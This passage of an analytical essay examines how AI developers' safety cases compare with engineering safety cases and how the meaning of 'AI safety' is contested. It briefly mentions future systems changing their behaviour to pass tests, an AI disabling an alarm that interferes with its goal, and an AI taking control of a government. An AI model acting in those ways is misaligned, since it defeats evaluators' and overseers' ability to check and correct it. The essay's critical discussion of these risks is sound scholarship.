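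The main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers start a safety case during design, but in the AI papers, according to Feakins and colleagues, developers finish a model, test it, and then call it safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Their chief example is the paper by Clymer and colleagues, who "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and tie each safety case to a "deployment window", the period in which the model will operate.

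Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to influence earlier decisions. Before building a new kind of model, for example, managers could consider the risk that nobody will be able to follow its reasoning. They also sketch how a developer might deal with a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model gets this knowledge from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Human feedback can also make a model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that. A reviewer who reads a record of these decisions learns why each safeguard is there and what its drawbacks are,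 which a test score at release would not show.

The AI papers cover more of a model's life than the complaint suggests. Clymer and colleagues include internal use in their "deployment decisions", say that others could adapt their method to training decisions, and would require a new assessment before a developer extends the deployment window. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, but they also describe how a safety case should develop over a system's whole life. The developer sketches the argument while building the model and uses the sketch to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data. After release, the developer checks the case's assumptions against experience, for example by measuring whether the model refuses the share of harmful requests that the case assumed. Buhl and colleagues want safety built into the design "rather than tagged on at the end", which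 is very close to what the critics are asking for.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but consider it brief. They say that Hilton and colleagues similarly mention steps during development without exploring them. They also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal for separate documents, such as a "pretraining safety case", because it splits up a process whose stages affect one another. But the Ministry of Defence also asks for separate reports at successive stages of a project, so the objection holds only if the separate AI cases don't share a body of argument and evidence.

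The critics make a stronger point about organisations. They read Hilton and colleagues as saying that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments matter more as systems become more capable. The Nimrod example supports their view, because people who did not read one another's reports let a dangerous aircraft keep flying.

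AI researchers recommend through-life work, but their safety case sketches include little of it. This gap will matter more as models improve. Tests of a finished model are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way in use. Buhl and colleagues warn that future systems may change their behaviour to pass tests, and that safety cases may then have to rely on evidence from the training process or from inside the model. If a developer doesn't keep records during training, it won't be able to produce them just before release.

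### Fixed rules, risk cases and security

Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards" where possible. Their model is rules such as one in aviation that requires a navigation system to determine an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, at a specified reliability. They also want regulators to make explicit the safety argument behind each rule. Feakins and colleagues object that a hard standard is rigid, whereas a safety case should change along with the system, but Clymer and colleagues do not propose to freeze any system's safety case.

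British offshore law already combines a flexible safety case with fixed deadlines and required contents, so this kind of mixture has a precedent in engineering. Buhl and colleagues go further and suggest that, once regulators have learned from earlier safety cases which practices work, they could replace safety cases with precise rules for systems that are no longer at the frontier. Feakins and colleagues themselves would like industry standards for AI hazards.

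They next object that Clymer and colleagues revive the "risk case", which the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected. They add that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. They have the history right, but the ministry's decision isn't evidence against what Clymer and colleagues propose, because the ministry rejected only a new name and Clymer and colleagues want a second document. Outside experts would write it, and the two sides would argue in person, much as they do before the FDA's advisory committees. Regulators would fund the outside experts so that at least as much effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

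An outside risk case could also help with an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes him as fearing that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects" because researchers would be trying to argue that their model is safe. This is closer to Leveson's point about confirmation bias, which applies to engineers too, than to the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, although they say it echoes theirs. Unless someone else has the job of looking for evidence that the model is unsafe, a developer that starts its safety case on the first day of training will simply have longer to look for reassuring evidence.

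The critics also say that the term "national security safety case", from an Apollo Research paper, would surprise safety engineers, who have usually kept safety and security apart. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, describe safety as the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as the harm the environment may do to the system. A single incident with a frontier model can involve both. If a thief copies the model and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the theft is a security failure and the attack harms the environment. An assurance case can have any top-level claim, so engineers could use one to cover the whole chain. The Apollo paper's phrase is therefore imprecise, but the idea behind it need not be unsound.

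### A disputed reading of the defence standard

The critics also cite a paper that they think shows how misunderstandings spread. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. One opposing view it considers is that tests exist only to support safety cases. On that view, tests need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", and then "testing can stop". A developer would then need to show either that its model lacks a dangerous capability or that it reliably refuses dangerous requests, but not both.

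Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man. The Ministry of Defence has no such rule, since it expects contractors to keep a safety case up to date and to reassess the system when new evidence appears. The definition that Bowen and colleagues quote, which they credit to a 1997 defence standard on safety-related software, does not say when testing may end either. But the critics treat the sentence as an account of the standard, when Bowen and colleagues are describing a view that they go on to answer by arguing that tests should also guide a developer's wider safety strategy. They never object that real safety cases do not work this way, so the misreading remains, though it is smaller than the critics suggest.

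A good engineering safety case would probably include tests of both what a model knows and whether it complies with dangerous requests, because the defence standard calls for diverse evidence. In a trial by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75 per cent of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the knowledge scores would have missed this difference.

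### A worked example: novel cyberattacks

The most specific complaint is about the template for cyberattack risks by Goemans and colleagues. Its claim C2.2 is that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". According to Feakins and colleagues, the template offers evidence for this claim but no argument connecting the evidence to it.

Elsewhere in the template, Goemans and colleagues do supply arguments. They connect the risk models for conventional attacks to test results, and state what has to be true for each step to work. For novel attacks, which nobody can test in advance, they ask instead for three kinds of evidence:

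- The developer monitors the use of its model and follows new trends in cyberattacks, with help from government bodies and groups that share information about threats.
- It has a written procedure for revising the safety case if a new kind of attack appears.
- It has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline quickly.

All three concern how the developer will respond to signs of trouble. They could support a claim that the developer will notice a novel attack and limit the damage, but not a claim of "no risk". That claim is stronger than necessary, because the claim above it in the template is only that the model poses no *unacceptable* cyber risk.

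Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a model for a year and run it only on its own servers. An engineer might claim that the remaining risk of a novel attack is acceptable for this release because the developer would detect an attack, decide what to do and withdraw the model before serious harm occurs. A reviewer can check this claim by looking at how long each step takes. If detection takes five days, the decision two and the shutdown one, the developer needs eight days, which is too slow to stop an attack that cuts off a city's power on the third day.

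Goemans and colleagues list this problem as a defeater and note that monitoring may be too slow to catch harm from models that people download and run themselves. Another defeater they list is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. They don't answer either one, but say that a comprehensive safety case should explain how the developer will deal with them. An engineer could address the second by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for sales, and by running a drill to test whether that person can get the model switched off.

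The template could also support a better argument. It starts with the easiest attacks only for conventional ones, but a developer could extend the same reasoning to novel attacks, since a model that cannot find a simple flaw in a program is unlikely to invent a new way of breaking in. The developer would still have to consider whether a weak model could make attacks more frequent or larger in scale, which Goemans and colleagues leave for later research. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could also point out that no earlier language model had led to a novel attack, but a developer would have to check this again for every new model.

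An engineer might find another gap in how Goemans and colleagues classify attacks. They define a conventional attack as one whose techniques people understand and currently observe, and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition. Yet they assume that the two categories together cover every possibility, and call this logically true because the two are opposites.

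| Part of the case | In the template | What a full engineering case would add |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "No risk" of novel cyberattack | The remaining risk is acceptable for one particular release |
| Context | A note that the developer should specify the type of release | Who has access, by what means and for how long |
| Hazards | No list, because the attacks are unknown | The outcomes to prevent, such as a long power cut, whatever the method of attack |
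| Argument | None between claim and evidence | Reasons to expect detection and withdrawal before serious harm |
| Evidence from development | None for this claim | Records of training decisions that limited the model's skill at attacks |
| Evidence about response | Monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency procedure | Results of drills, with the time each step took |
| Defeaters | Two, without answers | An answer to each, or an admission that it remains open |
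| Residual risk | An assumption that someone else has set the acceptable level | A duty holder who accepts what remains |

The critics are therefore right that something is missing from this claim, but they blame the notation, and both CAE and GSN allow evidence to be linked directly to a claim. In their own example of an AI safety case, Feakins and colleagues also attach evidence directly to the lowest goals. Their top-level goal, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is as sweeping as "no risk". They examine only two of many hazardous events, and much of their evidence is published research on AI safety in general, whereas a real case would need records about one system. Their contribution is to group the controls for each hazard by whether they apply during development, at deployment or afterwards, which prompts the developer to look for evidence from every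 stage.

### Does the record of other industries still count?

The argument behind these complaints is that a company publishing a "safety case" invites people to trust it as they would trust the safety case for a reactor. Feakins and colleagues argue that the record of the older industries supports AI safety cases only if developers apply some of those industries' techniques.

The critics acknowledge that every document on their list draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form, so the break with engineering is not complete. They also put their argument more loosely, saying that the rationale breaks down if the methods of the two communities are "deeply divergent". Divergence is a matter of degree, so whether the argument holds depends on which methods are missing.

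If AI safety cases leave out the parts of the engineering practice that prevented most accidents, engineering's safety record is weak evidence that they will work. The same would be true of a hospital that copied pilots' checklists but not the rule that any crew member may stop a take-off, if that rule prevented most accidents. Nobody has compared safety cases with and without each part, so nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from each.

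The limited evidence favours two parts of the engineering meaning: the work of identifying and controlling hazards, and scrutiny by outsiders. The 2003 review that Wilkinson cites found that offshore safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. After both Piper Alpha and the Nimrod, investigators blamed the lack of serious scrutiny by anyone outside the team doing the work. Clymer and colleagues propose versions of both parts for AI, adapting an engineering method for finding failures and calling for outside auditors who can revoke a certificate. But a company can use the term "safety case" without adopting these proposals, and Google DeepMind's framework lets the company decide whether to accept its own safety case. The record of other industries therefore gives some support to Clymer and colleagues' proposals, but much less to a safety case that only the company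 that wrote it has to accept.

Borrowing only some engineering methods can also be legitimate, because others may not suit AI. The critics doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness will work for large general-purpose models, since they have proved difficult even for more modest software. Other methods would need adapting. Feakins and colleagues compare the capability thresholds in company frameworks with safety integrity levels, which engineers derive from a risk assessment and use to decide how much a safeguard must reduce a risk. The comparison suggests that developers are missing a step, because they use capability thresholds mainly to decide when they need safeguards, rather than how good those safeguards must be.

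ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") can help with existential risk only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm. The critics point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this problem. They are too hopeful, because any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss is worth an infinite amount, so no cost could ever be grossly disproportionate. The developer would have to keep reducing the chance until it was zero, or not release the model at all.

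### Does novelty excuse the gaps?

Buhl and colleagues answer several of these points in advance by stressing that the work is new. Developers have no established method for writing a frontier AI safety case. Nobody fully understands how the models work, people use them for almost anything, and experts disagree about what an adequate case would look like. Buhl and colleagues still want developers to start writing safety cases, because they expect the method to improve through practice. Goemans and colleagues likewise say that the engineering literature supplies only a foundation, which may not transfer well to frontier AI.

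This is a good defence of a research sketch but a poor one of a company that uses a safety case to decide on a release, and Buhl and colleagues do not offer it for that purpose. They warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. They also say that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can be reasonably confident that the risk is acceptable, which in practice means waiting until someone can write an adequate safety case.

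### Engineers who use the term for AI

Other assurance specialists share many of the critics' worries but still want safety cases for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps. Engineers first describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements, check that these requirements deal with the hazards, specify the design, and verify that the finished system meets its requirements. The eighth step is the assurance case, which draws on the other seven.

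According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault. The software that caused two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes could act on one faulty sensor, and nobody had dealt properly with that hazard. AI developers put much of their effort into testing models against thresholds, but a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the thresholds are wrong.

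General-purpose models make the early steps hard because the developer does not know how other companies will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications must do the first five steps, and that model developers should ask which general claims would be most useful to those companies. In the AI frameworks they examined in 2024, they found only weak methods, such as red teaming, and safeguards that adjusted the model itself. They compare relying on such safeguards to a fox guarding the henhouse, and prefer an independent guard, a well-tested component that checks what the AI does.

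*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of assurance case, in which each step of the argument is deductive. The argument "The model failed these hacking tests, so it cannot help attackers" does not qualify. The developer would have to add the premise that any model able to help attackers would have passed the tests, and then find evidence for it. This rule exposes hidden assumptions but requires more work.

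Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse. Goemans and colleagues had treated each claim in their template as true or false, and had suggested that later researchers attach probabilities and work out which defeaters matter most. Barrett and colleagues took up both suggestions. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, although the attempt could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they used language models instead of human experts in a Delphi panel, whose members give estimates and revise them over several rounds. Other people can rerun the panel and inspect its reasoning, but models with similar training may share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Barrett and colleagues also propose a way for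 developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

Other papers include the missing elements in their definitions. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, the top-level claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle" while it operates within a defined scope. This claim includes both the setting and the commitment to safety over the system's whole life, which most of the AI definitions lack, although a scope is easier to define for a military system with a single purpose than for a chatbot. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the arguments a developer can use into types. Arguments from a system's capabilities are only one type, alongside comparisons with other systems,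 formal risk assessments and compliance with recognised standards.

Habli, one of the three critics, is also the lead author of *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which he wrote with Hawkins, McDermid and four others. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Feakins and colleagues cite the paper for the principle that a safety case should follow a system from the start of development to its retirement, and for analysing the whole system as well as its components. They name the paper and the work of Barrett and colleagues as research to build on. Habli evidently thinks an AI system can have a proper safety case, but he objects to the ones AI developers have sketched so far.

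## Have AI developers redefined "safety" itself?

Two papers by safety specialists give different accounts of how AI has changed the meaning of "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have replaced the engineering meaning with a vaguer one that lets them lower their standards. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the word has spread to harms that safety engineers used to leave to other people, partly because governments and civil society groups wanted it to.

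Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Sarah Myers West is its co-executive director. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to nuclear plants and led the safety evaluation of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes software. Laura Fearnley works at York with Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics of AI safety cases.

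### Alignment and capability in place of hazards

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" as systems engineers do, to mean preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, usually to protect people, the environment or, in defence, military assets. They say that in AI the word has come to mean either alignment or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They call this "safety revisionism", replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives.

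Neither alignment nor limited capability is the same as safety. Suppose a hospital connects an AI assistant to the W1, the imaginary morphine pump, and a nurse types in ten times the intended dose. If the assistant carries out the order, it is doing what its user asked, and the patient may die. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon can also give a patient the wrong dose, and its weakness may make that mistake more likely.

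Khlaaf and Myers West add that nobody can assess safety in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular design of aircraft against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and do not approve a "generic" vehicle that might fly, float or drive. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of how safely it would help an army choose targets.

Khlaaf and Myers West overstate the contrast between safety and alignment. They themselves say that engineers must prevent hazardous effects "including due to the system intent itself". If an AI system disables an alarm because the alarm interferes with its goal, that goal is a cause of the hazard, and alignment research is an attempt to control it. The mistake is to treat alignment as the whole of safety rather than as one control. They also do not show how common this mistake is. They cite six documents, two of them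 company policies, for the claim that AI researchers conflate safety with alignment or capabilities.

There is firmer evidence that a related term, "red teaming", has changed meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test an organisation's equipment and whether its defenders can detect the attack and respond. In AI, red teaming usually means probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then trains it to avoid. This can be done without testing any defenders.

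Khlaaf and Myers West also think the new vocabulary has made safety easier to dismiss. They quote JD Vance, the US vice-president, who said in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and in the same passage called for reliable power plants. Power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering, so Vance was evidently using "safety" to mean something else. But one speech cannot show that developers' vocabulary led him to dismiss safety, since a politician who wants fewer rules may be impatient with it under any definition.

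### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West trace the change in vocabulary to a decision that no public body has made: how much risk from AI is acceptable. In their view, developers have made that decision themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West's model for how it should be made is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis.

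Starr separated estimating a risk, which is a scientific task, from deciding whether to accept it, which also depends on what the public values. He held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the estimate, and he saw technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society.

Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, each further day of disability is worse for a person than the last, so one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each. A societal scale measures the total. In modern usage, individual risk is one person's chance of being killed in a given year, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. He thought that autocracies and military organisations relied too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies used a mixture.

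In 1981 he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 0.1 deaths a year per million. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also gives the target as 10<sup>-8</sup>, but 0.1 in a million is 10<sup>-7</sup>.) For a town of 10,000 people beside a reactor, the limit would be one death a year and the target one death in a thousand years.

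Starr had worked on commercial nuclear power, so he was a technologist proposing a threshold for his own industry. That is compatible with his principle as long as someone else decides whether to adopt the threshold. The same should apply to AI researchers. The example thresholds in the papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues are suggestions that a government could reject. Google DeepMind's framework, however, allows the company to set its own threshold and then rule that its model has met it. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection is much stronger against a company that does this than against the researchers.

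Democratic control doesn't require a vote on every numerical limit, either. British offshore law relies on the ALARP test instead of a maximum death rate, and a regulator outside the industry judges whether a company has met it. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) takes a similar position. It treats acceptability as a social question of "to whom" and "given what else", which the people affected should help answer, either directly or through representatives they trust, such as regulators. The two diagnoses agree on this point, and AI companies have no good answer to either.

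### What a safety number demands

Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate the precision they want with a table of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), the engineering scale for how reliable a safeguard must be. The "probability of failure on demand" is the chance that the safeguard fails when needed. The "risk reduction factor" is the factor by which the safeguard reduces the likelihood of the accident.

Suppose that without the button lock on the W1, one patient in 100 would take a dangerous overdose, and that the hospital's regulator will tolerate one in 100,000. The lock must then make an overdose 1,000 times less likely, so it may fail at most once in every 1,000 times a patient tests it, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

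| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Failure-free trials needed to show the minimum for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 30,000 |

The first three columns come from Khlaaf and Myers West. The last is a separate calculation, which assumes that testers see no failures at all and want 95 per cent confidence:

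1. If the lock fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it works in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
2. The upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.
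4. For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, 3/*n* must be below 0.001, and *n* must be about 3,000.

If the lock fails once during the tests, the manufacturer needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

The trials must also be representative and independent, which is harder to arrange for an AI model than for a lock. Three thousand rewordings of one dangerous request are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. People who want to misuse a model look for a request that works, then reuse and share it, rather than picking requests at random. If the developer retrains the model, the developer must also show that the old results still apply.

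The table still gives a sense of scale. In the trial by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 complied with 10 to 15 per cent of dangerous requests. If an engineer treated refusal as a safeguard in its own right, that result would fall short of SIL 1. Later models may refuse more reliably, but to claim SIL 3, a developer would have to test a model against thousands of varied attacks and find that none succeeded.

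A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable one safeguard must be after someone has decided what level of harm is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West introduce their table as an example of risk thresholds, but a SIL is not a threshold of acceptable harm. Trials alone also cannot establish the risk of a disaster such as a reactor meltdown, because nobody can repeatedly cause meltdowns to measure it. Nuclear engineers estimate how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would cause a meltdown, and calculate the overall risk.

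Developers of general-purpose models cannot yet do the same with much confidence. Habli says this is because nobody can fully trace how a model arrives at an output, and because developers often avoid specifying a purpose, which leaves no fixed setting in which to estimate how likely harm is. In his example, a model recommends the wrong medicine because its training data included promotional marketing, a chain of causes that would be very hard to trace afterwards.

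Khlaaf and Myers West would conclude that such models don't belong in weapons or power stations, which is reasonable for those uses. But a safety argument can fit engineering practice without including a number, since the FDA accepts qualitative arguments for infusion pumps.

### The charges about safety cases

Khlaaf and Myers West define a safety case much as the Ministry of Defence does, and say that AI companies have redefined the term. Their main evidence is the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, under which the company would use a safety case to help set a target for how robust its safeguards should be.

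They object that a safety case doesn't set targets. People first decide what risk is tolerable, the target follows from that decision, and the safety case shows that the system meets the target. This order prevents a manufacturer from choosing a target to suit the product. If tests showed that the W1 caused one overdose per 500 patients, a manufacturer free to set its target in the safety case could declare that rate acceptable.

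The separation is not quite as strict as Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. They themselves say that a safety case must demonstrate that its targets are well-founded, which means arguing about the targets instead of simply accepting them. Under ALARP, a duty holder must also justify stopping at a particular level of risk. But in both cases someone else can reject the justification.

Khlaaf and Myers West also criticize the framework for presenting a safety case as a mitigation, meaning a measure that reduces risk. The lock on the W1's button is a mitigation, but a document arguing that the lock works is not, even if engineers may discover that they need a better lock while writing it. They see a safety case as the activity through which engineers look for hazards and check their controls, using established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations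 of failures that could cause it. They think red teaming is a poor substitute.

Both complaints are fair readings of the 2024 framework, but Google DeepMind had revised it by the time they were published. Version 2.0, from February 2025, made the safety case an assessment of the safeguards, which is much closer to the engineering use of the term. The company corrected its loose wording within a year, which is at least as consistent with carelessness about an unfamiliar term as with a campaign to redefine it.

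Their other example, Anthropic's "affirmative case", is weaker evidence because Anthropic did not call it a safety case. Their criticism of its content is better, and it holds whatever the document is called. One of the sample claims is that models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but it does not specify how large, how likely or over what period, so an engineer could not tell what evidence would be enough. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about work by other safety engineers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, whose lead author is Habli, also lacks concrete risk thresholds.

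### How "safety" has widened

According to the description of a 2026 episode of *Computer Says Kill*, a Computer Says Maybe podcast series on which Khlaaf was a guest, the AI industry is trying to "redefine and shrink" the safety field. Fearnley and Habli, by contrast, describe "safety" as a word whose meaning has broadened.

The idea of concept creep is borrowed from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression by a child that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. People later applied the word to milder behaviour, such as acts that were unintentional or happened only once, which Haslam calls vertical creep. They also applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

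To measure how far "safety" has moved, Fearnley and Habli need a starting point. They choose the definition that dominates safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International engineering standards use it, and many researchers present AI safety as an extension of this older field. Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety now also covers:

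- **Systemic injustice.** The British government's AI Safety Institute included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among a system's "safety-relevant properties". A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit covered fairness and disruption to the labour market.
- **Existential risk**, meaning the risk of human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The European Network for AI Safety, for example, describes the field as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI.
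- **Milder psychological harm.** Engineers already counted trauma and severe psychological injury. Some AI researchers now want safety tests to cover a chatbot's effects on its users' emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules in one setting, so they could do only certain kinds of damage. A chatbot can hold intimate conversations with millions of people at once and adapt to each of them. A remark that doesn't affect most users may badly hurt someone who is already depressed, which is one reason researchers have started to study harms that seem mild on average.

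They decline to say whether the widening is good or bad overall. One benefit is that people who assess risks are more likely to notice how different harms interact. Another is that, when "safe" could refer to many harms, people writing a safety case have to say which ones they cover, why those matter, and for whom they have reduced the risk. Readers can't guess whether a chatbot's safety case covers loneliness, though they can guess that the W1's is about overdoses.

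Broadening the meaning of "safety" has overloaded the term and divided researchers. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Other researchers object to including existential risk, and some who work on safe AI don't want to be associated with the movements that promote it.

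A vague concept also makes "safetywashing" easier. Fearnley and Habli take the term from a paper by Ren and colleagues, who use it for presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as advances in safety. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives fewer false answers to medical questions and calls this safety progress. If the model just knows more medicine, it may be as willing as the old one to explain how to poison someone. Readers could check whether the "safety" score rises whenever a model becomes more capable. If it always does, it may measure little besides capability. Ren's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, a group known for its warnings about extinction. People who worry about existential risk can therefore object to hollow safety claims too, which Khlaaf and Myers West overlook when they portray technologists as all gaining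 from a vague definition.

### How strong is the evidence of creep?

Fearnley and Habli quote enough examples to show that people use "safety" in all these ways. They don't measure how often each use occurs or when it became common, so they give little evidence of how fast the range of meanings widened.

Part of the vertical change also happened among engineers. The Ministry of Defence, for example, explicitly added psychological injury to its definition of harm, and nothing suggests that AI companies influenced that. In an article for a safety engineers' newsletter, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether their own community could realistically expand the scope of safety to deal with the moral, social and economic harms of AI. The engineers' concept of safety was therefore already changing when Fearnley and Habli used it as their baseline.

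A deeper problem is that creep and redefinition both assume a single concept that started out with the engineering meaning. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) gives a different history, tracing fears about powerful machines back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a "catastrophe" in which machines would come to dominate people. If Wang is right, many researchers who worry about existential risk inherited a separate tradition and never held the engineers' definition. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this in a footnote, where they say that their account covers differences between safety in general and AI safety in particular, as well as changes over time.

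If AI researchers' broader use of "safety" arose separately from engineers' use, "redefined" is the wrong word for it. But they took "safety case" directly from British industry and cited the defence standard for it, so engineers can reasonably expect them to keep the meaning it had there.

### Rival definitions

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition centres on physical and psychological harm and damage to property and the environment. He considers discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy serious whether or not they count as safety matters, and wants engineers to take them into account where they are causally relevant. For example, a hospital should not adopt a safety measure that worsens existing inequalities. He classes malicious harm as a security matter.

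In *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament, Rough (2026) reports that the UK government takes AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate". This removes the boundary that Habli draws between safety and security. Rough also notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend an even broader account, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They see this account as in tension with the tendency to describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems, and with the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They would therefore resist both the definition Khlaaf and Myers West give and the one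 they attribute to AI developers.

Their account is a good way to decide who belongs in a research field. Fearnley and Habli, citing them, point out that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and how others judge their work. But a broad field doesn't need a broad safety case. A study of bias in hiring software can count as AI safety research without showing whether a particular model is acceptably safe for a particular use, as a safety case must.

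Policymakers have also used conflicting definitions. Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Blueprint treats discrimination as a safety matter, while the bill mainly concerns incidents with mass casualties or great financial damage. A model could be safe under one document and unsafe under the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means. This vagueness helps people sign a declaration at an international summit, but a safety case has to name the harms it covers.

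The table applies three of these definitions to some invented cases.

| Case | Safety science, as Fearnley and Habli describe it | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | SB 1047, as Wang describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one patient | Counts | Counts | Too small |
| A hiring tool unfairly rejects women | Peripheral at most | Counts | Too small |
| A companion chatbot leaves users slightly more anxious | Too mild | Counts | Too small |
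| A model helps a terrorist to kill thousands of people | The deaths count, though engineers may treat the attack as a security matter | Counts | Counts |
| An AI system takes control of a government without hurting anyone | A new kind of harm | Counts | Only if the financial damage is great |

The first row shows how the meaning of "safety" can widen and narrow at the same time. The public debate has added harms that engineers never covered, while some laws and company frameworks focus on disasters and leave out ordinary injuries, which have always been part of engineers' work. Fearnley and Habli describe the whole debate, and Khlaaf and Myers West describe mainly what developers do within it, so both accounts can be correct.

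### Is a catastrophe a safety matter?

Khlaaf has criticized claims about existential risk more openly since the 2025 paper, including in a series of statements from autumn 2026 listed by the AI Now Institute. She told CNN Business in September that scientific claims require falsifiability, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". In *Nature* the same month, she called threats of AI wiping out humanity "fear-mongering" and said she was far more concerned about unreliable AI in settings where errors can kill. In November, *WIRED* reported that she distinguishes real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and thinks the field of risk assessment already has rigorous methods.

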